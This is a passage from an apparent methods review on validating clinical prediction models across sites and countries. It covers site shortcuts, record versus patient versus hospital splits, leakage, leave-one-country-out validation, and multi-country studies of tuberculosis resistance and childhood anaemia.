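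To test how much of this gap came from prevalence, Polak and colleagues removed speakers until about 19% of every cohort had depression. For one model, the gap between the two kinds of test shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing about as many speakers without changing the prevalences left the gap at 0.209, so the smaller sample did not explain the drop. The interval around 0.023 ran from −0.067 to 0.115, so some gap may remain. Two of the cohorts had only 10 and 11 speakers with depression.

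Some models trained at several centres also work well elsewhere. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compares ten foundation models and finds that they still detect tumours well when the test slides come from different centres. The models did clearly worse at sorting small patches of tissue into several types, a drop that did not appear when the training and test data came from the same sources.

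### Checking for a site shortcut

Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization in Parkinson's Gait Classification*, ran a series of checks on a public dataset from three American sites, where 65 people with Parkinson's disease and 68 without it walked over a pressure-sensitive walkway. A logistic regression on 159 measurements of their steps distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.882. Nobody appeared in both the training and test data, so participant leakage can't explain the result.

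The easiest check is to count the diagnoses at each site.

| Site | With Parkinson's | Without |
|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

Of the 4,420 pairs these people form, only the 304 within VA-Seattle (7%) compare two people from the same site. Such a table shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it. It also depends on correct site labels. Sifat and colleagues at first merged JHOC and Bayview, which would have looked like one perfectly balanced site. They discarded those results when the official description of the data revealed the mistake.

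To measure how well the site alone predicts the disease, researchers train a site-only baseline, a model with the site as its only input, and test it on the same patients as the clinical model. In the gait data this baseline had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.882 for the gait measurements and 0.755 for age and sex alone. Site, age and sex together gave 0.953, and adding all the gait measurements did not improve the AUC (0.950).

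A model can outperform a baseline that predicts the diagnosis from the site alone and still rely partly on the site. *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling* reports that such a baseline reached an AUC of 0.67 for autism. The paper's own model did substantially better, and the paper concludes that it was not merely exploiting the site. But the model may still have used the site along with signs of autism. The pneumonia network also beat its baseline, with an AUC of 0.931 against 0.861, but it was far weaker within each hospital.

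A baseline can use any suspicious feature, not only the site. Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, trained models on 245 slides of brain tissue from one German hospital to tell whether the patient had a tumour, an inflammation or neither. The models reached AUCs of 0.912 to 0.921, but a baseline that used only the size of the slide reached 0.877, because the hospital had obtained the samples in two ways that yielded different amounts of tissue. When the task was to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart, the size baseline reached only 0.535 but the models still reached 0.906 to 0.921, so they must have used something else.

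Calculating the AUC within each site removes the benefit of recognising the site, since everyone compared comes from the same place. Only VA-Seattle had both diagnoses. A model trained and tested on its 35 people had an AUC of 0.668, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.477 to 0.836, which includes both chance performance and a useful test. This model was trained on far fewer people than the pooled model, which could explain part of the drop. A within-site AUC also wouldn't reveal a shortcut inside the site, such as the two kinds of X-ray equipment at Mount Sinai.

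Sifat and colleagues also trained a model on the JHOC patients and Bayview controls and tested it at VA-Seattle, where its AUC was 0.576 (0.375 to 0.770). They call this a stress test rather than an external validation, because all the patients in the training data came from one site and all the controls from another. When the participants walked at a hurried pace, the pooled AUC was 0.835, but the within-site AUC was 0.506 and the model transferred to VA-Seattle had an AUC of 0.487.

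With more sites, researchers can calculate an AUC for each one and then combine them, so that differences between sites don't inflate the result. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) does this for that reason. It includes a cohort only if it has at least 30 possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, a low threshold that 3 patients with the outcome and 10 without it would meet. Within-site AUCs also can't be used to measure how much a pooled AUC would have been inflated. In *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of antibiotic resistance at four hospitals, adding the hospital's identity to the model changed the median AUC by less than 0.001. But these AUCs were calculated separately for each hospital, so raising every patient's score at one hospital by the same amount wouldn't affect them, because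 the patients would stay in the same order.

Another check is to predict the site from the clinical features. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a simple method that keeps the images, processing and network the same and replaces the clinical labels with the name of the source dataset. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network told four public X-ray collections apart almost without error.

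Tests of whether data can identify the site are better run among people with the same diagnosis, because if sites have different shares of ill patients, signs of the disease also help to identify the site. Among people without Parkinson's, gait distinguished Bayview from VA-Seattle with an AUC of 0.883. Among people with Parkinson's, it distinguished JHOC from VA-Seattle with an AUC of 0.956. All three sites used the same equipment models, software and protocol. Differences between the people themselves probably explain part of these results. Those without Parkinson's averaged 79 years old at Bayview and 68 at VA-Seattle, and age and sex alone distinguished these two groups with an AUC of 0.848. As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, finding site information in a model's features doesn't prove that its diagnoses depend on it.

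The remaining check is to shuffle the diagnoses among the patients at each site, then train and test the model again. This breaks the link between features and disease within a site but keeps each site's prevalence, so an AUC that stays high suggests the model is using a shortcut. Sifat and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.498 when they shuffled diagnoses across all 133 people, but 0.867 when they shuffled within sites, close to the 0.908 that the same simplified procedure gave with the true diagnoses.

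This result is less damning than it looks. Everyone at JHOC had Parkinson's and nobody at Bayview did, so the shuffling could not change 98 of the 133 diagnoses. It also preserved any real signs of the disease that separated those two groups. Sifat and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a description of the data and calculate no p-value from it.

The check works better when every site has both diagnoses, as in the depression recordings. After shuffling, pooled testing on those recordings still gave an AUC 0.060 higher on average than testing on a left-out cohort. The difference was only 0.003 for the three Mandarin cohorts alone, which had similar prevalences. The models can therefore use differences in prevalence when they have nothing else to learn from, but they may rely on them less when the true diagnoses provide real signs of disease.

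Nobody can separate the effect of Parkinson's disease from the effect of the place with data from these three sites. The disease does change how people walk, and Sifat and colleagues don't claim that the walkway measurements are useless.

### When the site carries real clinical information

In the two-country example, a patient from country B really is more likely to be ill, so a model for use only in A and B would give more accurate risks if it took the country into account. Van Calster and colleagues suggest that developers consider the type of centre as a predictor, and in the ovarian cancer study malignant tumours were much more common at oncology centres than elsewhere. If developers declare such a predictor, a new hospital can also check and correct it.

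Predictions can go wrong when the model infers the country from something else, such as the type of scanner. Suppose it has learned to recognise country B's scanners, and a hospital in country C uses the same scanners but has country A's prevalence of 10%. Country B's odds of disease are 1 and country A's are 0.11, so the model multiplies the odds for everyone in C by nine. An average patient there, with a true risk of 10%, gets a predicted risk of 50%.

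Hospital factors can also reflect a doctor's judgement. A model could predict from the hip X-rays, with an AUC of 0.79, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A doctor may do this because she suspects a fracture. A program that reads X-rays with no doctor involved could reasonably use this information. But if the doctor who ordered the X-ray treats a high predicted risk as new evidence, she may be counting her own suspicion twice.

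Removing all site signals does not always improve a model. If one hospital treats more advanced tumours, the features of advanced disease also identify that hospital, so a training method that suppresses site signals could suppress those features too.

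## How data are split, and what each split can show

The speech models for depression beat chance on new speakers from familiar cohorts but not on a cohort left out of training. Both results are correct because the tests measured different things. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a rule for choosing between such tests: whatever will be new to the model in use must also be new to it in the test.

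| Split by | New to the model in the test | Claim the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A scan, recording or visit, often from a familiar patient | The model works on further records of patients it already knows |
| Patient | People | It works on new patients at the same hospitals |
| Hospital | A hospital with its own equipment, staff and patients | It works at new hospitals in the same countries |
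| Country | A whole health system | It works in new countries |
| Time | Later patients and later care | It keeps working at the same hospitals |

### Records and patients

Many patients supply more than one record. For example, an eye clinic photographs both eyes, and software cuts a long recording of brain activity into short segments. If a developer splits the records at random, most test patients also appear in the training data, and the model can do well by recognising patients whose diagnoses were in that data.

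Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical numbers. Thirty people, half of them ill, each supply 20 stretches of a brain recording. The developer runs a ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the 600 stretches into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model classifies 97.0% of the stretches correctly. When the developer instead holds out all 20 stretches from one person at a time, accuracy falls to 71.0%, and ranges from 50% to 95% between people.

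Splitting by record also makes the sample look larger than it is. If each person supplies m records and any two records from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then N records carry roughly as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 records per person and a correlation of 0.6, the 600 stretches are equivalent to 600/12.4, or about 48, independent ones.

Measured data show the same effect on a smaller scale. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, used 306 recordings from 165 people with and without Parkinson's disease, measuring the forces under their feet as they walked. Three kinds of neural network predicted a short stretch of signal from 1.28 seconds of earlier signal. The table gives the error as a fraction of the signal's variance, so 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always predicting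 the average.

| Test data | GRU (recurrent network) | MLP (simple network) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stretches, which may overlap with training | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.144 |
| Same recordings, no overlap | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.160 |
| New people | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

Overlapping stretches explain less than a quarter of the rise in the GRU's error. The rest appeared only when the model was tested on new people. A developer relying on the random split would also have chosen the wrong model, because the GRU was the best of the three on random stretches and the worst on new people.

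Subramanian then looked at the 54 people who had at least two recordings. Training on a different recording of the same person cut the GRU's error from 0.218 to 0.156, and the errors of the other two networks by about 0.02 each. A baseline that learns nothing from the training data did not improve. Training on a person's data can therefore reduce error for that person even when the whole test recording is new. The reason is less clear, because a separate test of whether the networks' internal representations identified individuals was not significant. The networks were forecasting a signal, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a diagnosis.

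A split by record is the right test for a device that learns from a patient's earlier recordings and then makes predictions for that patient. For nearly every other claim, all of a patient's records have to stay on one side of the split.

A model can still use site shortcuts when data are split randomly by patient, and in small datasets the test result is also unreliable. Baygin and colleagues describe 120 patients, 20 of them ill, with 15% set aside for testing, which gives 18 test patients, about three of them ill. Over 20 random splits, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%, and the test set that gave the best result had only one ill patient. In a large dataset, the training and test sets differ only by chance, as Debray and colleagues point out, so the test adds little. Collins and colleagues also object that a researcher who dislikes the result can split the data again.

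They prefer the bootstrap, which uses every patient both to build the model and to test it. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the patients, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. The developer then repeats the entire model-building process on this sample and scores the resulting model on both the sample and the original patients. The first score minus the second estimates optimism. After about 500 repeats, the developer subtracts the average difference from the score of the model built on all the data. This corrects for overfitting, but it doesn't measure how the model would perform at another hospital.

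### Hospitals

Baygin and colleagues also constructed an example with three centres, each with 200 examinations, half from ill patients. Ten-fold cross-validation with all the centres mixed gave an accuracy of 93.0%. Training on two centres and testing on the remaining one gave accuracies of 89% at centre 1, 80% at centre 2 and 61% at centre 3. At centre 3 the model flagged 57 of the 100 ill patients and 35 of the 100 healthy ones.

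Pooling the three held-out results gives 76.7%, which describes none of the centres well. Treating the 600 examinations as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 80%, which excludes the results of two of the three centres. A claim about new centres rests on three observations, one per centre, so collecting thousands more images at these centres would narrow the interval without providing any information about a fourth.

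Results from three centres can't rule out a worse result at a fourth. If all four centres come from the same pool and nothing else is known about them, the fourth is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it has a one in four chance of falling below centre 3's 61%. With ten tested centres, the next has a one in eleven chance of being worse than all of them.

Sometimes the results agree closely. Collins and colleagues cite a model for clinical deterioration in covid-19, developed with data on 74,944 adults in nine regions of the UK. When the developers left out one region at a time, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. That is good evidence that the model would work similarly in other British hospitals, but all nine regions share one health system. Subramanian's data came from three studies in a single public database. Leaving out a whole study raised the GRU's error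 from 0.196 to 0.215, a much smaller rise than the one between people the model had trained on and new people. Subramanian does not call this test an external validation.

### Leave-one-country-out validation, step by step

Holding out one country gives one result, which may be unusually good or bad by chance. Leave-one-country-out validation, a form of internal-external cross-validation, holds out each country in turn. Other forms hold out hospitals, regions or studies. Suppose a developer has data on patients from six countries, A to F, and 20 candidate versions of a model, which differ in their settings and number of predictors.

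1. Remove every patient from country A.
2. Remove country B as well. Using only C to F, work out the preprocessing (such as the values that replace missing data, and the mean and standard deviation that put each measurement on a common scale), select the predictors and train all 20 candidates. Score each candidate on B.
3. Return B and repeat step 2 with C, D, E and F removed in turn. Average each candidate's five scores and choose a winner by a rule written down beforehand.
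4. Redo the preprocessing and the selection of predictors on all patients from B to F. Train the winning candidate on them and fix the treatment threshold.
5. Apply this model, unchanged, to country A. Record the AUC, calibration, sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals.
6. Return A and repeat steps 1 to 5 for each of the other countries.
7. Report the results for all six countries, and only then any average.
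8. Run the selection and training again on all six countries to produce the final model.

Steps 2 and 3 are called nested tuning because the choice among candidates happens inside each round and never involves the country held out for testing. Each round trains 20 × 5 + 1 = 101 models, so six rounds train 606. Training that many is quick for a logistic regression but may be impossible for a large neural network. A developer can reduce the number by trying fewer candidates, or by fixing the settings in advance and skipping steps 2 and 3. Collins and colleagues also accept a single split that leaves out one or more whole regions or countries, if the dataset is very large and the full procedure would take too much computing.

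With only three countries, step 2 trains each candidate on a single country. The developer could instead tune on a split by patient, but would then tend to choose settings that work well in places already in the training data, including settings that exploit site shortcuts. The result for the held-out country would still be valid, but the model would probably perform worse than it could have.

Preprocessing and selection of predictors have to happen inside each round of cross-validation because both can leak information from the test data into training. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate this with 60 patients, 10,000 predictors made of pure noise and randomly assigned diagnoses, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. With so many predictors, some match the 60 diagnoses by chance. Accuracy is 93.3% if the developer picks the best matches using all 60 patients before cross-validation, but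 51.7% if the selection is repeated inside each round using only that round's training patients.

Information from test patients can leak into a model even when their diagnoses are not used. In another constructed example, 240 patients come from four batches of measurements with different shares of ill patients. Scaling the measurements with the mean and standard deviation of all 240 patients gave an accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 82.5% when using only the training patients' mean and standard deviation. Baygin and colleagues deliberately made the batches small and very different, and the gap would often be smaller in a large, uniform dataset. A hospital that adopts a model could legitimately scale its patients' measurements by its own averages, but the test then has to include that step, with averages from patients who are not in the test.

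Such mistakes are common in published work. *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, a review of models for chronic kidney disease, rated 49 of 57 publications at high risk of bias. Selecting features outside the cross-validation was a recurring fault. In several publications the researchers calculated the outcome from variables that the model also used as predictors, and some reported accuracies close to 100%.

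### Why the final model has no test of its own

Leave-one-country-out validation on data from six countries produces six results from six models, each trained on five countries and tested on the sixth. The developer then releases a seventh model trained on all six countries, which leaves no patients in the dataset to test it on.

The six results are still the best available estimate of how the seventh model will perform in a new country, since the same procedure produced all seven models. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because the seventh model was trained on data from one more country than the others. Its settings may also differ from those chosen in any of the rounds.

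A developer could also score the final model separately in each of the six countries. These scores would be descriptive, not a test in six countries, because patients from every one of them helped to train the model. A good score for country D would be no evidence about a new country, although a poor one would be informative, because a model that performs badly in a country it was trained on is unlikely to do better elsewhere. In the three-centre example, separate scores for each centre would probably look at least as good as the 93.0% from mixed cross-validation and would not reveal the 61%. The mixed result is a fair estimate for new patients at those three centres, and Baygin and colleagues advise reporting it next to the held-out results without averaging the two.

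The final model can be tested on a seventh country whose data were kept out of all earlier steps. Collins and colleagues generally advise against this during development, because those data could improve the model. They recommend building the model on all the data, checking it by internal-external cross-validation, and leaving external validation to later studies that each focus on a particular target population. They also criticise journals that refuse development papers without an external validation, since this encourages researchers to add a small or unrepresentative sample just to meet the requirement. Van Calster and colleagues argue that one good external validation is not enough to call a model validated, because performance varies between places and over time.

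### Time

The antibiotic study *ARMD-Predict* estimates how much performance a model loses on later patients. Its 23 main models had a median AUC of 0.71 on a random split by patient, with training and test patients from the same years. In 21 comparisons, training on earlier cultures and testing on later ones lowered the AUC by 0.04 on average. The median AUC for future patients is therefore probably nearer 0.67.

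Collins and colleagues describe a dilemma in splitting data by time during development. If the developer trains on the older patients, the released model reflects outdated care. If the developer trains on the newer ones, the test shows only how the model would have performed in the past. As with splits by country, the solution is to use the split to estimate the drop in performance, then train the final model on all the data.

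The effects of time and place are also hard to separate when cohorts cover different years. If country A's data date from 2010 and the other countries' data from 2020, a poor result in A could come from the difference in country or the difference in year.

Information can also leak backwards in time within one patient's record. The antibiotic models use a patient's earlier prescriptions as predictors. In the data first extracted at Stanford, 53.8% of cultures came from patients recorded as having received an antibiotic that same day. Because only the date was recorded, the researchers could not tell whether the prescription came before the culture or after it, when the doctor already suspected an infection. After they removed all same-day records, the median time since the last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days. In another part of the study, they split the data by calendar date without keeping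 each patient's records together, so some patients may appear on both sides of the split.

### Choosing by the test score

A held-out country no longer provides an independent test once its results influence a decision about the model. In *ARMD-Predict* the researchers trained on three hospital systems and tested on the fourth, but kept the results for only one held-out system, Mass General Brigham. They also used the mean AUC there to choose among several versions of their pooled models, and acknowledge that this choice was not independent of the evaluation. Mass General Brigham is an American hospital system, but the same problem would arise with a held-out country. The bias was probably small here, because the versions performed almost equally well.

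The inflation can be substantial when developers compare more versions on fewer patients. Suppose a developer compares 50 models, all with a true accuracy of 86%, on the same 200 test patients. Chance alone moves each score by a few points, and Baygin and colleagues calculate that the best of 50 independent scores will average 91.2%. In practice the scores of similar models rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation. On new patients, the selected model would score about 86%.

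Test data can leak into the choice of threshold and calibration method in the same way. The antibiotic researchers used the test data to find the lowest predicted chance of success above which an antibiotic worked in at least 95% of observations, then reported how many of the same observations lay above it. Because they chose the threshold to reach 95% on these data, the result doesn't show whether it would reach 95% in other patients. They also tried two corrections to the predicted risks, kept whichever version had the lowest calibration error on the test data, and reported that error. They state that both results need independent validation.

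Developers can also choose which countries to keep. Collins and colleagues mention that internal-external cross-validation may lead researchers to drop a cluster where the model does poorly and develop a new model. There may be good reasons to do so, such as unreliable records in that cluster. But if researchers then report the average over the remaining countries, it will be too favourable, because they removed the worst one after seeing its score.

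The same problem arises when many teams share one external cohort. If 50 teams each test once and the best results attract the most attention, the field as a whole has selected a model by its test score. Later teams also copy what worked in earlier papers. To avoid counting repeated tests on the same public dataset as independent replications, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, another review of kidney models, recorded which studies reused it.

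Researchers may keep adjusting models until the score looks good. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Too many values fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Repeated analysis would produce this pattern, but so would leaving disappointing figures out of abstracts, and the distribution of values is not enough to tell the two apart.

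### Datasets of unknown or shared origin

All of these splits assume that the developer knows where the patients came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets on stroke and diabetes from Kaggle, a website where users share data and compete to build models. They checked the datasets against nine items on the origin of data from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. According to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the study, neither dataset met any of the nine. Nobody could establish when, where or how the data were collected, or whether the patients were real.

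Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies with models based on these two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. Journals have since retracted seven articles. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect similar problems in possibly thousands of papers that use data from several online repositories. In *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, Dominy describes another flawed Kaggle dataset that reached the medical literature.

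Data of unknown origin weaken multi-country validation even if the patients are real, because a developer can't leave out a country without knowing which patients belong to it. Two public datasets with different names may also contain some of the same people, for example if one is an edited copy of the other. A model trained on the first and tested on the second would then be tested on some of the patients it was trained on. Baygin and colleagues recommend searching for exact and near-identical records across training and test data and tracing every processed file back to its source.

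Foundation models make this harder to check. A pathology team may train a small classifier on slides from country A and test it on a public collection from country B. If the underlying foundation model learned its general features partly from that collection during pretraining, the test slides are not entirely new. Most pretraining uses no diagnoses, so the effect may be small, but the scaling example showed that data can leak without them. The risk is greater for models trained on images paired with written reports, because the reports often contain the diagnosis.

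Leave-one-country-out validation doesn't solve this unless the developer pretrains the foundation model again for each held-out country, without that country's images. Baygin and colleagues allow developers to reuse a feature extractor if it was fixed independently of the current labels. That is reasonable when the pretraining data included no test patients, but an outside team can confirm this only if the company or laboratory that built the model publishes a list of its data sources. Otherwise the safest test data are records that were never public, or that hospitals collected after pretraining ended. If only part of a test set overlaps with the pretraining data, researchers can score the overlapping and new patients separately to see whether the overlap affects performance.

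### Protecting the test data

The simplest safeguard is to lock the model before anyone sees the test results. A locked model is the weights, every preprocessing step with its fixed values, and the treatment threshold, all in a form that somebody else can run. Few published models meet this standard. OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined about 4,000 studies and found shared code in only 12% of them, and that code was rarely reproducible. Without a runnable model, other researchers can at best rebuild something similar, so only the developers can test the original.

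A registered protocol commits the researchers to an analysis before they run it. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* recommends preregistering the analysis plan, and White and colleagues also call for published protocols. For a multi-country test, the protocol should name the countries to hold out, the main performance measure and the rule for choosing among candidate models. It should also say who may open the test data and when. Baygin and colleagues suggest keeping a version history of the model alongside this rule, so that readers can check whether anything changed afterwards. Registration is less useful if the researchers already know the data well, because they may suspect which country will give poor results.

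The strongest arrangement is to leave the test data with someone who has no stake in the model, such as a hospital group or a public body. The developers send in the locked model, and the holder runs it and returns the results without releasing the patients' diagnoses. This makes it much harder to tune the model to the test, provided the holder limits the number of attempts. Developers who can submit 50 versions and see every score can still choose the one that scores best on the test. The holder should also publish every result, because Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish external validations in which their own model does badly.

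## What happened when models were tested in countries outside their training data

Leave-one-country-out validation needs patient records from many countries in one format, which are hard to assemble. In 2026, two research teams had such records, one for drug-resistant tuberculosis and one for childhood anaemia. In most other tests abroad, researchers try a finished model in a single new country and use one hospital or one survey to represent the whole population.

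### Leaving out one country at a time

Doctors often treat tuberculosis that resists rifampicin, a standard drug, with a combination that includes another antibiotic, a fluoroquinolone. Some strains also resist fluoroquinolones, and many clinics have no quick test for this. In *Predicting resistance to fluoroquinolones among patients with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis*, Shao, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate the risk of fluoroquinolone resistance from facts a clinic can record at the first visit, such as age, weight, job, other illnesses and earlier tuberculosis treatment. Their 5,175 patients came from eight countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

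| Country | Patients | Resistant to fluoroquinolones |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 1,193 | 20.6% |
| Belarus | 1,028 | 52.0% |
| Georgia | 966 | 30.6% |
| Moldova | 777 | 35.8% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 536 | 13.1% |
| Azerbaijan | 263 | 54.4% |
| Romania | 251 | 44.2% |
| Ukraine | 161 | 57.8% |

Shao and colleagues compared logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With training data from all eight countries, the AUC was 0.70 to 0.72 after correction for optimism. When they left a country out of the training data, the AUC there was slightly lower than the pooled model's AUC in the same country, for every country and algorithm. Part of this gap arose because the pooled model had been trained on the test patients, rather than because the countries differed. Compared with a model trained only on the left-out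 country's data, the AUC was lower by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 0.1. Some of that variation is due to chance, since an AUC near 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08 with Ukraine's 161 patients and about ±0.04 with Kazakhstan's 1,193.

The pooled AUC is weaker evidence than it appears, because ranking patients only by their country's resistance rate gives an AUC of 0.68, by the counts in the table. Shao and colleagues kept country out of the predictors, but other entries can still indicate it, since countries coded some answers differently and left different ones blank. The held-out results are better evidence because each test uses patients from only one country. They were only slightly worse than the pooled model's results in the same countries, so the models had learned something about resistance that applies across countries.

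Most of the models' predictive performance probably came from treatment history. Among patients whose previous treatment had failed, 387 of 515 (75%) had resistant infections, compared with 652 of 2,896 (23%) among the newly diagnosed. A score based only on the five categories of treatment history reached an AUC of 0.68 in the pooled data. Treatment history was also the only predictor that mattered in every country and for every algorithm. The importance of other predictors varied by country. The number of people a patient met each day mattered more in Azerbaijan, and body mass index and age mattered more in Ukraine, although a model trained on 161 patients can easily pick up such patterns by chance.

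The earlier worked example used the lowest and highest resistance rates in the table, and a predicted risk of 20% should have been 69%. The real error would be smaller, because treatment history accounts for some of the difference between countries. Shao and colleagues judged the models by AUC and AUPR, which don't measure this kind of error. They also kept only the years in which a country's rates were fairly stable and more than 80% of patients had a resistance test, so their data may have been more stable and complete than the data the models would be used on in practice.

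The anaemia study covers a much wider range of places. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, used household surveys of 68,856 children aged 6 to 59 months in 16 countries, including Armenia, Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Jordan. A child counted as anaemic if their blood haemoglobin, adjusted for altitude, was below 11 grams per decilitre. The predictors included the child's age, height and weight, recent illnesses, the mother's education, household wealth and altitude. Besides logistic regression and XGBoost, the team tested LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables of data. TabPFN receives labelled examples along with the new patient's data and predicts without further training.

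The paper's abstract gives a within-country AUC of 0.59 to 0.76 and a held-out AUC of 0.58 to 0.69. The appendix has a wider range for both: 0.529 to 0.764 within countries, and 0.495 to 0.701 in countries left out of training. These are the simple averages over the 16 countries, with the extremes:

| Algorithm | Mean AUC, trained in the same country | Mean AUC, trained in the other 15 | Lowest held-out AUC | Highest held-out AUC |
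|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.633 | 0.495 (Bolivia) | 0.678 (Guatemala) |
| LightGBM | 0.665 | 0.621 | 0.569 (Ghana) | 0.688 (Guatemala) |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.626 | 0.576 (Liberia) | 0.701 (Guatemala) |
| TabPFN | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.585 (Liberia) | 0.690 (Guatemala) |

Brima and colleagues conclude that the country matters more than the algorithm. That fits the within-country results, where the algorithms mostly scored within 0.05 of one another while scores ranged from about 0.6 to 0.76 across countries. It fits the held-out results less well. In Ghana, logistic regression scored 0.668 (95% confidence interval 0.651 to 0.685) and LightGBM 0.569 (0.551 to 0.587), a gap about as wide as TabPFN's between its best and worst countries. In Bolivia, logistic regression did no better than guessing, while the other three algorithms scored 0.64 to 0.66.

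Logistic regression had the lowest average AUC within countries but the highest AUC in 10 of the 16 held-out countries. Its AUC fell by 0.03 on average when it predicted for a new country, while TabPFN's fell by almost 0.06. A flexible model can fit patterns peculiar to its training countries that don't help it predict elsewhere. However, the two models had nearly the same average AUC in held-out countries, so logistic regression's smaller drop reflects its lower starting point.

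Bolivia's result has several possible causes. Many Bolivians live at altitudes that are rare in the other countries. Logistic regression multiplies altitude by a fixed weight, so very high altitudes produce extreme scores, whereas a decision tree treats all altitudes above its highest cut-off the same. Every Bolivian record also lacked at least one predictor, probably because the survey didn't include it, and the model was given a typical value from the other countries instead. The Bolivian survey also dates from 2008, while most of the others were done after 2015.

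### Local, pooled and foreign training data

In both studies, models trained on a country's own patients performed well compared with models trained on many more patients from elsewhere. Among the tuberculosis models, local logistic regression and XGBoost often matched or slightly outperformed the pooled versions, with AUCs of up to 0.8 in some countries. The difference was less consistent for the neural network. Shao and colleagues gave the local models only the predictors that all eight countries recorded, so a local model might have done better still with every predictor its country recorded.

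In all 16 countries in the anaemia study, XGBoost and TabPFN models trained on local data outperformed versions trained on the other 15 countries. In Armenia, for example, XGBoost scored 0.764 when trained on data from about 1,050 local children at a time, but 0.641 when trained on data from 67,543 children in the other countries. The misweighted predictors described earlier could explain this.

These comparisons favour the local models somewhat. The local scores come from internal validation, so the test patients shared clinics or villages with the training patients, and in the household surveys some may have been their siblings. The foreign models' training data had no such overlap with the test patients. A local model would probably lose some of its lead at a hospital that had supplied no data, or in the next survey. The local AUC for Armenia also has a wide confidence interval (0.678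 to 0.830), because its sample was the smallest of the 16.

Local training also needs enough local patients. Logistic regression trained on Liberian children had an AUC of 0.529, compared with 0.594 for the one trained on the other countries, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Brima and colleagues also trained models on small samples from each country. With fewer than about 200 local children, TabPFN did better than the other three algorithms. In Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia, its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than logistic regression's at the smallest sample sizes. With more children, the difference shrank and the tree methods caught up.

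These results do not show that a country should ignore foreign data. The anaemia study compared purely local with purely foreign training, and the tuberculosis study pooled all patients with equal weight. A model trained on pooled data and then adjusted to local patients may do better than the models in either study.

### Transfer in one direction

Brima and colleagues also trained each algorithm on one country alone and tested it on each of the other 15, giving 240 combinations of training and test country. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.72 for most combinations. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia did comparatively well in other countries, whereas those trained in Armenia or Jordan mostly did badly. Some logistic regression models had an AUC as low as 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

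A model that transferred well from country A to country B did not necessarily transfer well from B to A. Differences in altitude can cause this asymmetry. Nearly everyone in Gambia lives close to sea level, so a model trained there learns nothing useful about altitude and misses a strong predictor in the Andes. A model trained in the Andes loses little performance in Gambia, because all the children there get about the same altitude term, which hardly changes their ranking.

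Altitude can't be the whole explanation, because it was also an important predictor in Jordan, whose models did poorly in other countries. Sample size can't be either, since Jordan supplied more children (4,209) than Ghana (3,742). Brima and colleagues suggest that models work more widely when they are trained in countries where anaemia has many causes, including poor diet, infection and poverty. This is plausible, but the surveys didn't record malaria or inherited blood disorders as predictors, so the data can't confirm it.

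Models trained in Armenia had the highest within-country AUC of all 16 countries but were among the worst when used in other countries. This shows the risk of choosing a model by its score in the country where it was trained.

Some countries were hard to predict wherever the training data came from. In Liberia, even the best local model reached an AUC of only 0.608, so the held-out AUC of 0.576 to 0.594 was only slightly worse. A hospital that sees only the held-out figure could blame the foreign data for a limit imposed by the predictors.

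Brima and colleagues report that TabPFN had the best calibration, with an average expected calibration error of 0.042. They measured this on children from the same country as the training data, so the study does not show whether the predicted risks would be well calibrated in a new country.

### When there was little to transfer

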